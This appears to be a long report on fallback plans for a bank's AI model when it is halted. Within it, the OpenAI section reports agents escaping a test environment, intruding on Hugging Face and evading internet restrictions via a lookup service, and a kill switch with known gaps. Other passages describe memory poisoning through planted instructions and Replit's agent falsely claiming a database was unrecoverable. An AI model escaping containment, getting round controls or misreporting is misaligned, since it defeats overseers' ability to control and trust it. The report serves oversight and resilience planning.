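This result depends on the assistant handling nearly all the questions by itself. Customers who ask where their refund is and are told "a colleague is looking at it" may ask for a person.

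| Questions that also reach a reviewer | Cases per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.75 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 14 | 35 | 0.875 | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 37 | 0.925 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 7 | 40 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

The assistant could reduce the wait by collecting the order and payment records for each case. If this cut the reviewers' time per case from six minutes to four, utilisation would fall to 0.5 and the mean wait to about 20 seconds. The assistant should show reviewers the records without a recommendation. If the bank doesn't trust the assistant to pick the right records, a short program can fetch them instead.

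Drafts can also add to the reviewers' work. Suppose the assistant proposes paying each refund, updating the order and notifying the warehouse as three separate steps. With the freezes, that makes 80 approvals an hour, which gives the four reviewers only three minutes for each, even if they do nothing else. The bank should combine the steps for each refund into one case.

### What read-only mode still lets through

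Some lookups change records. Opening a customer's message may mark it as read, and a clerk who works through the unread messages will then miss it. Some credit checks leave an entry on the customer's file that other lenders can see. A tool's name doesn't reveal such effects, so the bank should run each lookup on a test account and compare the records before and after.

A lookup can also send information out of the bank. If the assistant searches the public web for a customer's name and the details of a disputed payment, the search company receives both. The bank can't take that information back, even though the assistant has changed nothing. The bank could limit the assistant to internal sources during the halt, or have a program remove personal details from each search.

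The assistant's memory may still be writable, since the definition of read-only mode covers only changes outside the assistant. This matters if the bank halted the assistant because of tampering. A planted instruction could enter the memory during the halt and have no effect until the bank restores the assistant's permissions. The bank should switch off long-term memory or store new notes separately until someone has checked them.

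The data may also be out of date. Read-only systems often use a copy of the main database so that they can't damage the original, and the copy may lag by several minutes. If a reviewer freezes a card at 14:00 and the copy updates at 14:03, the assistant will tell a customer who asks at 14:01 that her card is still active. The assistant should say when its data was last updated and send anyone with an urgent question to a reviewer.

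People can also act on the assistant's advice and do what it no longer can. If it wrongly advises a customer to move her savings to another account, she may make the transfer herself, and the payment system will accept it because it comes from her. An agent in read-only mode could also give false information, as Replit's agent did when it claimed that nobody could recover the deleted database. HackerNoon reports that Replit did restore it, but a customer who believed the agent might have stopped trying.

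### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice removed tools from its own research systems in 2026, on a much larger scale than a bank would need. In July, its agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune says OpenAI didn't name those four.

OpenAI immediately paused all research runs using its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. Staff then examined each research workload, and some resumed while others needed changes first.

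By 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI had also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody is using them. It reported great cost and delays to its research, while work on customer products continued.

In September, an agent that was not permitted to access the live internet sent questions to a public chatbot through a gap in the restrictions on a service that computers use for lookups. Otherwise, the agent could reach only a stored copy of the web, which is close to what a bank would call look-up only. Fourteen of its questions contained clues from its task. In a bank's system, those clues could have been customers' details.

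The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's rule gives staff only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on a critical alert. A bank that switches its assistant to read-only mode should therefore have the software confirm that the change took effect.

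OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, with tool use "defined broadly". The broad definition made sense because a list of dangerous-looking tools might well have left out a lookup service. OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further by trying to break its restrictions. It also added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented this access.

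The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began by OpenAI's count. That count starts on 20 September, the date of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the affected run, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter. The internet remained off limits when training resumed, and OpenAI had said it would not resume training the model involved.

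There is little outside evidence on how well the repaired restrictions work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

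Anthropic took a similar but narrower step by temporarily suspending some of the tests that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an identification number. The software running the model checks this number before producing output, and produces none if staff or a monitor has ended the job. OpenAI didn't want to rely on each job's own code for this check, because that code varies and changes often. Jobs in which models act as agents also need an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, had called for structured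 safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

A stop can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to save time. With a similar delay at the bank, which handles 25 refunds an hour, an average of 0.24 refunds would go out after the decision to stop them. That is tolerable on an ordinary day, but an assistant that someone has tampered with could send hundreds in that time, so the bank would still need its cap of ten unconfirmed refunds.

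Control Room denies every request if the service itself fails. This is reasonable for research, which can usually wait, but a bank that copied the design would also stop answering customers during a failure.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program around the model may also keep running after Control Room has cut off the model. At the bank, that program could still send a refund the model had requested a moment earlier, so the bank would have to revoke the payment key too. OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has used the service or how many stops were false alarms.

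### When read-only mode is the wrong choice

Read-only mode doesn't help if the fault is in the answers. Suppose an update has made the assistant misstate the fee for transfers abroad in 3% of its replies to the 70 questions it gets each hour. Over an eight-hour halt, about 17 customers would get a wrong answer, even though the bank had removed the payment key. Showing fixed text or rolling back the update would be better.

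A fault in what the assistant reveals is worse, because read-only mode still lets it look up and report account information. If it has begun to show customers each other's transactions, the bank has to withdraw the assistant's access to accounts, even though this will send the reviewers 30 more requests an hour.

The mode also needs a working model, so it would not have helped a bank that relied on Claude Fable 5 during the suspension.

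Read-only mode is also a poor fallback when the system's essential job is to act. The bank's assistant could show a customer each new payment on her stolen card but couldn't freeze the account. The bank could allow the assistant one action, freezing the account of a customer who has proved her identity, and cap the number of freezes per hour. If the bank doesn't trust the assistant with that, a clerk or a simpler program has to handle the freezes.

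## Decisions that no default should settle

Some freeze requests would be hard to judge even for the bank's clerk on call. Suppose a message arrives at three in the morning from a phone the bank doesn't recognise. The writer says someone has stolen her bag and asks the bank to freeze her account, but she can't pass the identity check because the bank sends its codes to her usual phone, which was in the bag. If she is the account holder, a thief may be emptying the account. But the writer could be a former partner who wants to cut the account holder off from her money.

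If the bank automatically approves requests to freeze an account, an impostor can leave a customer unable to buy food or a ticket home. If it automatically refuses them, a thief can keep spending. Leaving the request until morning has the same effect as refusing it. Any of these defaults can harm a customer before a person has reviewed the request.

Waiting decides a case if the harm becomes permanent before a reviewer reaches it. If a thief needs 20 minutes to empty the account and the reviewer opens the request after 40, the review comes too late. No automatic default is safe when waiting, approving and refusing can all cause serious, lasting harm. The expected-loss method used for refunds helps little here because it assumes that the bank can pay for its mistakes afterwards.

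### Four tests

An operator can find these decisions before a halt by asking four questions about each type of case:

- Could a mistake cost someone their income, home, health, freedom or life?
- Would the mistake be hard to reverse, or to make up for with money?
- Would the person be unable to protect themselves in the meantime, perhaps because they don't know about the case or have no savings?
- Does the law entitle the person to a judgement by a human being?

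A timeout default should not be final if its effect is grave and lasting and the person can't avoid it, or if the person has a legal right to a judgement. A grave effect alone isn't a sufficient reason, since staff may be able to reverse it within the hour.

| Decision | Grave? | Hard to undo? | Can the person protect themselves? | Right to a judgement? | May a default settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
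| Refusing an €80 refund | Rarely | No | Usually | Rarely | Yes |
| Freezing someone's only account | Often | Partly | Not without cash or another account | Sometimes | No |
| Finding that someone committed benefit fraud | Yes | Partly | Not if the letter never arrived | Usually | No |
| Refusing urgent medical treatment | Yes | Often | Rarely | In several US states | No |

The answers can differ from person to person. An €80 refund is a small matter for most customers but not for one who needs it to buy medicine today. The bank could add a button that lets customers mark a refund request as urgent, and send those requests to a reviewer.

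According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the US Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight when an AI output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services. The department also forbids its staff to rely on AI output alone to arrest people, impose civil penalties or refuse benefits. But the latest revision of its AI policy lets the chief AI officer waive even these prohibitions where the law and government-wide policy permit. An officer with too few staff would be most tempted to grant a waiver when many cases are awaiting human review.

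### Unanswered questionnaires in Michigan

The US state of Michigan treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. It used a computer system called MiDAS to check claims for unemployment benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) later explained that if MiDAS received conflicting information about a claim, it could stop payment, record an overpayment with fraud penalties and send out a questionnaire. Steve Gray, a lawyer who helped claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system automatically found fraud if it received no response within ten days.

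MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state auditor reported a similar result for appeals: the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases. People with strong grounds are more likely to appeal, so the 8% figure on its own could exaggerate the error rate, and neither figure covers every case.

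Estimates of the number of people harmed also differ. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a minimum of 20,000, while Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

Silence can be weak evidence of fraud even if fraudsters are much more likely than honest people to keep silent. In an invented example, 10,000 people receive a questionnaire and 5% of them have committed fraud. The questionnaire goes unanswered by 80% of the 500 fraudsters and 40% of the 9,500 honest people, some because they have moved or don't understand the questions. That leaves 400 silent fraudsters and 3,800 silent honest people, so a rule that treats silence as fraud is wrong about roughly 90% of the people who don't answer (3,800/4,200).

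Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that a problem importing data also led Michigan's MiDAS system to often accuse people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. The auditor also found that the agency hadn't properly notified people in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Someone who never received the letters could therefore miss the chance to answer as well as to appeal.

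In 2017 the state agreed to broad reforms. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, and the state settled the case for $20 million. The agency's director acknowledged the 93% error rate in a letter about the system's $78 million replacement (Dale, 2023). The new system also has other purposes, so only part of its price is for repairing these mistakes.

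Michigan could have recorded "no answer" and left the question of fraud open. It would still have had thousands of cases to review, but it wouldn't have accused anyone because of a lost letter.

### Averaged income in Australia

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government asked people on benefits to disprove a calculation. It compared the income they had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If they didn't supply records of what they had earned each fortnight, the government could spread the annual income evenly over the year and claim back benefits on that basis.

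Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her A$13,000 annual income averages A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300, the scheme would treat each payment as A$100 too high and bill her for A$1,300. She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while on benefits.

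An expert witness to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. The calculation was harder to disprove because people needed old records. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. By late 2016, some people would have needed payslips more than five years old.

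*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for an inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

The scheme lasted for years after its faults became known. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. A court had to rule on the scheme because a successful appeal corrected one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. An operator could keep a faulty default from persisting in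 this way by suspending it once a set share of appeals succeeds.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts raised through averaging. The settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. The inquiry had a budget of about A$30 million, and the government later accepted all 56 of its recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia.

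The Commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. No refund could make up for those deaths, and the average size of the debts does not reflect them.

### A clinician's decision before a refusal

Several US states now forbid insurers to let AI alone refuse approval for medical treatment. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treating the patient. A refusal can meet the tests for a consequential decision within days, because an illness may get worse and few patients can pay for the treatment themselves.

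Four states passed restrictions on AI in health insurance in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona, for example, requires a health care provider to review a claim or request before the insurer refuses it. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more laws. California had already passed a law in 2024, which AGORA's *California SB 1120 (Health care coverage)* (2024) summarises as preventing AI from replacing a provider's decision.

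The laws differ in how far they restrict AI's role in refusals. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions "wholly or partly" but lets insurers use them for administrative support and fraud detection, according to the American Medical Association. In Washington, only a licensed physician or health professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary, and the reviewer must evaluate the specific clinical issues, according to The National Law Review. That requirement is useful because a reviewer can sign a refusal without examining the case, as happened at Cigna.

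Colorado's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets an AI system assist with fast approvals but requires a qualified professional to review and approve any refusal on medical grounds. This distinction makes sense because a mistaken refusal can harm the patient's health, while a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money. Some treatments can also do lasting harm, so even automatic approvals should cover only routine care that a doctor has requested.

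The distinction also matters when the system halts. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and its AI system helps approve 850 of them quickly. Its doctors review the other 150, which takes 25 hours a day at ten minutes each. If the system stops and every request goes to a doctor, the reviews take 167 hours. The insurer could approve 600 requests using a fixed list of treatments it always covers, which would reduce the doctors' work to 67 hours without refusing anyone. It would still need many more doctors than usual.

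A rule about refusals doesn't by itself help a patient whose request nobody has opened. The patient goes without the treatment even though the insurer hasn't refused it. A requirement that a clinician decide therefore needs a deadline and some protection for patients while they wait.

Federal policy may limit what the states can do. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), private plans under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, may use AI to help with prior authorisation if they consider the patient's individual condition. The National Health Law Program, which campaigns for patients' rights, argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that a presidential executive order on AI threatens enforcement of the state laws. The order's practical effect will depend on how states and courts respond.

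### The right to a human decision in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers a wider range of decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

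In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right broadly in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A company therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding a formal step after the important calculation.

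The same reasoning could apply to a timeout default. If a bank's software refuses a loan because no reviewer opened the application by Friday, no person has made the decision, and a court would probably treat the refusal as solely automated. The bank would then have to qualify for one of the exceptions and, in most cases, give the applicant a way to reach a person.

Article 22 applies to decisions, so an endless wait may fall outside it. Article 14 of the AI Act lets overseers stop a high-risk system but doesn't entitle the person affected to a decision afterwards.

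### Weapons that cannot complete an engagement

The consequences are gravest when a system can use force. The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one should attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

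All these weapons should complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. If its radio link has failed, nobody can give it that input, so it has to stop. A weapon that can still complete the engagement within those limits doesn't have to stop merely because it has lost contact.

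The 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was more explicit about lost communications. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they wouldn't select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version has no such sentence and mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure. The 2023 version also explains that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets.

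The change may matter less than it seems. Under the 2023 definitions, a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact is an autonomous weapon, so it would generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The old version also let senior officials approve exceptions. Both versions allow a waiver of this review for urgent military need.

Even stopping can lead to deaths, for example if a ship's defences wait for an answer while a missile approaches. The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, including those that protect bases and crewed vessels from sudden or overwhelming attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only equipment. People exercise their judgement mainly before the attack, when they switch the system on and decide where and against what it may fire. This is better than a general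 timeout default because they can consider the particular place and threat, but it still depends on the situation not changing.

These rules may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

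Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change and that it made sense to update the directive as technology advanced. Much depends on the details of the new text. Separate guidance on choosing targets, revised in April, already envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If a person monitors the system's actions instead of deciding whether to take them, it matters much more what happens when that person doesn't respond.

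### The objection from delay

Delay also harms people, and every case has some outcome at its deadline, even if the operator hasn't chosen one. A bank with no default for freezes has in effect chosen to wait, probably without working out whom the delay will harm. If reviewers can decide 60 of 100 urgent cases in time, a rule that only people may decide leaves 40 customers without a timely decision. An automatic rule that is right nine times in ten might serve most of those 40 better.

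This objection is right that operators need a rule for the deadline, but the rule doesn't have to settle the case. It can send the case to someone with more authority, protect the person in the meantime, or both.

A US military memorandum on drone defences takes the first approach. It tells officials to treat delays in approving them as an operational risk and to consider interim or conditional approvals when tests show the risk is low or manageable. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the Secretary of War, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A missed deadline therefore escalates the request but doesn't approve it.

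Thirty days may be acceptable for permission to install equipment but would be useless for a stolen card, so the bank also needs something that works within minutes.

### Protecting people until someone decides

A provisional measure is a reversible arrangement that protects a person until someone decides the case. Courts and legislatures have long used such measures.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it ended their benefits. Stopping the payments first could leave an eligible person without the means to live while they waited for a hearing. The court accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never get the money back.

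Suppose an agency doubts the claims of 1,000 people who each receive $200 a week, a hearing takes four weeks, and 10% of the people turn out to be ineligible. Continuing the payments until the hearings gives $80,000 to ineligible people, while stopping them withholds $720,000 from 900 eligible people, some of whom may lose their homes. If the hearings take eight weeks, continuing the payments costs twice as much, which gives the agency a good reason to hold the hearings sooner.

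The court didn't extend this protection to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. One difference from welfare was that disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, so recipients were more likely to have other income. That consideration resembles the test of whether people can protect themselves while they wait.

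Detention rules can protect people in a similar way. Under Article 104 of Germany's Basic Law, the police can't hold someone on their own authority beyond the end of the day after the arrest. If no judge has ordered further detention by then, they have to let the person go. The question of guilt stays open, and the prosecution can continue.

A 1986 American law known as EMTALA requires hospitals that take part in Medicare to examine anyone who comes in for emergency care and to stabilise those with an emergency condition, without delaying either to ask about insurance. The hospital and insurer can argue about the bill once the patient is safe. The law covers emergencies only, so it doesn't help a patient waiting for approval of a long course of cancer treatment.

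The welfare and emergency-room rules work well because they move a possible loss from a person who can't bear it to an institution that usually can. They also leave the final decision open. But if nobody makes that decision, a provisional measure becomes permanent. A temporary stop on someone's benefits can last for months if the queue doesn't move.

### When two people need opposite things

Provisional measures are much less effective when protecting one person puts another at risk. Suppose the police have detained a man who threatened his wife. If they release him because no judge reviewed his detention in time, they protect his freedom but make her less safe. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed and one gets it provisionally, the other may die before anyone can review the decision.

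A narrower measure can sometimes reduce the conflict. A court may be able to release the man but order him to stay away from his wife's home. This restricts him far less than jail would, though she is safe only if he obeys the order or the police enforce it. There is no such measure for the hospital bed, so a doctor has to choose.

The freeze request at three in the morning is a conflict of this kind because the bank doesn't know who is making it. If a customer can prove her identity, there is no conflict and the bank should freeze her account at once. For other requests, the bank could delay one suspicious payment, set aside reviewers to handle freezes, or freeze the whole account for a fixed time.

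| Measure | If the writer is the account holder | If the writer is an impostor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-minute hold on one payment | Stops a large transfer for now | The customer can still make other payments | A thief can make many small payments |
| Reviewers reserved for freezes | A person decides within minutes | A person decides within minutes | Too few reviewers if many requests arrive at once |
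| A full freeze that expires after two hours | Stops the thief for two hours | Cuts the customer off for up to two hours | The thief can use the account again afterwards |

Holding one payment does the least harm to an innocent customer. It suits a sudden transfer of €4,000 to an unknown account, if payment law allows the delay. It is a poor response to a stolen card, because holding every new payment would amount to freezing the account.

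Reserving reviewers is the only one of these measures that produces a decision. If one of the bank's four reviewers handles only the five freezes an hour, that reviewer is busy half the time, and the mean wait is six minutes by the Erlang C formula. The earlier arrangement, in which all four reviewers take freezes first, keeps the wait under two minutes, so it is better unless the decisions require special training or the other cases take much longer.

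Even that won't be enough in a surge. Suppose thieves steal card details from a shop and 100 customers who can't prove their identity ask for freezes at the same time. Four reviewers can decide 80 of these cases in two hours. If every freeze expires after two hours, the bank will unfreeze the other 20 accounts without a decision, and thieves who wait until then can use those cards.

At expiry, the bank should instead send the case to a named duty manager and replace the full freeze with a narrower one. It could keep large transfers blocked but allow regular rent and bill payments, plus up to €100 a day on the card. A thief could then take at most €100 a day by card, which the bank can repay, and a customer targeted by an impostor could still buy food and get home. The limit wouldn't help a customer who has to pay €900 for a funeral that morning, so she also needs a way to prove her identity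 in person.

The reviewer has to be careful about how to check the story, because calling the number on file may reach the thief, who has the phone. The bank should also announce the freeze by more than one route, such as email and a message to the phone, and explain how to challenge it, because a customer who doesn't know about a false request can't object to it.

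## Choosing, rehearsing and ending a fallback

A fallback that suits one of the bank's functions can be useless for another. Read-only mode works for questions but not for freezes. The four reviewers can handle the freezes, but they can't keep up with the questions. The bank should therefore choose a fallback for each function before it needs one.

### Five questions about each function

The order of these questions matters:

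1. Is there a safe state? If so, the bank can stop the function and take some time over the rest. If not, a replacement has to be ready before the halt.
2. Can staff reverse the act? If not, a person should approve each one.
3. How long can a case wait before the delay does serious harm?
4. How many cases can people judge properly in that time? The bank should count the reviewers on duty at the worst hour and use the minimum review time.
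5. Is an earlier version fit for use? It has to be available, work with today's data and be free of the fault that caused the halt.

Reverting to an earlier version is the last option to consider, even though it is often the quickest. A bank that starts with it may give an old assistant control over payments when the bank only needed to restore question answering quickly.

The table assumes that the bank distrusts what the assistant does with money and accounts but trusts its answers.

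| | Customers' questions (70 an hour) | Refunds (25 an hour) | Account freezes (5 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state? | Yes, with a notice that replies will be late | Yes, once staff have settled the unconfirmed payments | No |
| Reversible? | Usually, if staff correct a wrong answer quickly | Partly, since the customer may have spent the money | Partly, since staff can lift the freeze but not undo its effects |
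| How long can it wait? | Until morning | About a day for most customers | Minutes |
| How many can people judge? | Up to 10 an hour, after the refunds and freezes | All 25 | All 5, if reviewers take them first |
| Earlier version fit? | Yes, with today's fee documents | Only after a successful replay | Only for customers who can prove their identity |
| First choice | The assistant in read-only mode | Reviewers | Reviewers, ahead of all other work |
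| If that fails | Fixed text for general questions, while the rest wait | Customers wait, except those with urgent claims | A simple program if the customer can prove her identity, otherwise a clerk on call |

If the supplier withdraws the model, read-only mode is impossible and the bank has to use the last row for questions. With fixed text, the backlog grows by 20 account questions an hour and reaches 160 after eight hours, which is unpleasant but tolerable. Customers who can't prove their identity still need the provisional measures described earlier.

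### When the backup fails with the original

In a common-cause failure, a single event disables both a system and its backup. This can happen when the two share a supplier, a network or a source of data. Human reviewers and the assistant can also fail for the same reason, for example if they log in through the same service or read the same outdated account records.

Even a small shared cause removes most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Reliability engineers use a beta factor, β, for the fraction of failures that hit both systems. With *p* as the share of time that each model is down, the share of time that both are down is roughly

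βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 0.1, this comes to 0.108%, or about nine and a half hours a year. A third model exposed to the shared cause would reduce this only to about 8.8 hours. The bank would gain more from a fallback that works differently, such as a clerk with direct access to the account system.

A shared cause of several failures can be hard to recognise from outside. On 2 June, according to OpenAI (2026), one configuration change overloaded infrastructure that several of its services used. Some ChatGPT users couldn't log in, the API became slow, and Codex rejected requests as if customers had sent too many. A bank's software might respond to that last error by waiting and retrying when it should switch to the fallback.

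The shared part can also belong to another company. On 23 July, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers cut off traffic to and from a whole region, which disrupted ChatGPT, the API, Codex and file features at the same time (OpenAI, 2026).

When a system fails, the surge in demand can overload its fallback even if the two share no equipment. If two equally large suppliers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, its customers can push the other to 120%. Waymo's cars overloaded their human helpers in a similar way during the San Francisco blackout.

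### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems on the same Thursday morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

| Service | Period of trouble (Pacific Time) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 to 10:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
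| ChatGPT and Codex | From 7:43, with a fix at about 8:17 and more errors later | A routing error, for the first period |

Sources differ by a few minutes on when the outages started, and by 40 minutes on when OpenAI's ended. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives an end time of 9:15. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55, which matches a copy of OpenAI's status record in Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026).

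The outages may have had a shared cause, but this is unproven. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Engadget reported that Anthropic hadn't said whether the two faults were related. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. The day after the outages, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) concluded that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

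Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later, but OpenAI blamed a routing error.

The clearest common-cause failure was among Anthropic's own models. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) reproduces the company's list of affected models, which included Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. A customer could not have avoided the errors by reverting from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's usual substitutes for Fable 5, were the last to recover. At 8:25 they still had raised error rates, while the Fable models were working normally again.

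Switching models does little good when several services fail at once, as Ticong (2026) warned in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. But a second supplier could still have helped that morning, because ChatGPT worked for over an hour after Claude's errors began. OpenAI's notice listed ChatGPT and Codex but not the API, so software that used the API may have been unaffected.

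Access to several models isn't enough if the software can't switch between them in time. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several suppliers, blamed its problems on the day of the ChatGPT outage on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't judge how likely such an event is to recur if suppliers don't explain its cause. Before signing a contract, the bank could ask each supplier which data centres and network providers its models depend on.

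### Rehearsing the fallback

Official guidance leaves most of the details to the operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One of its desired outcomes, Manage 2.4, is that organisations have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for replacing or deactivating a system that doesn't perform as intended. But NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the framework isn't a checklist, so a bank that follows it still has to decide how fast the replacement must work and how often to test it.

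NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which now carries a notice that the White House asked for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes have little bearing on fallbacks. The critical infrastructure profile announced on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page may be more relevant. It should recommend specific practices to operators, but in April 2026 NIST had released only a concept note.

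After the July network failure, OpenAI said it would expand its tests of regional failures and recovery. It gave no results from earlier tests, but the timings of real outages are a guide to what a drill should measure. On 23 July, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region 65 minutes after the trouble started. On 3 September, Anthropic announced 15 minutes after its first notice that it had identified the cause, then needed more than two and a half hours to end the errors. About five of the bank's customers ask for a freeze in 65 minutes, so the bank can't rely on a supplier to restore freezes in time.

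The bank could set a target, for example that a person can freeze an account within five minutes of a halt at any hour. It would then test this with invented requests on test accounts, including at night and without warning the clerk on call. Even if the bank ran 20 tests and all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so one night of successful tests is weak evidence.

A fallback drill should cut the connection to the supplier, because just announcing that "the assistant is down" won't show whether the backup program uses the same login service. The drill should also include somebody who has never worked without the assistant.

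A half-hour drill would leave 30 requests waiting, and the four reviewers would need about 51 minutes to clear them once the assistant returned. That delay is acceptable for a planned test on a quiet morning, and the bank can stop the drill if a real freeze request waits too long.

### Deciding that the system may return

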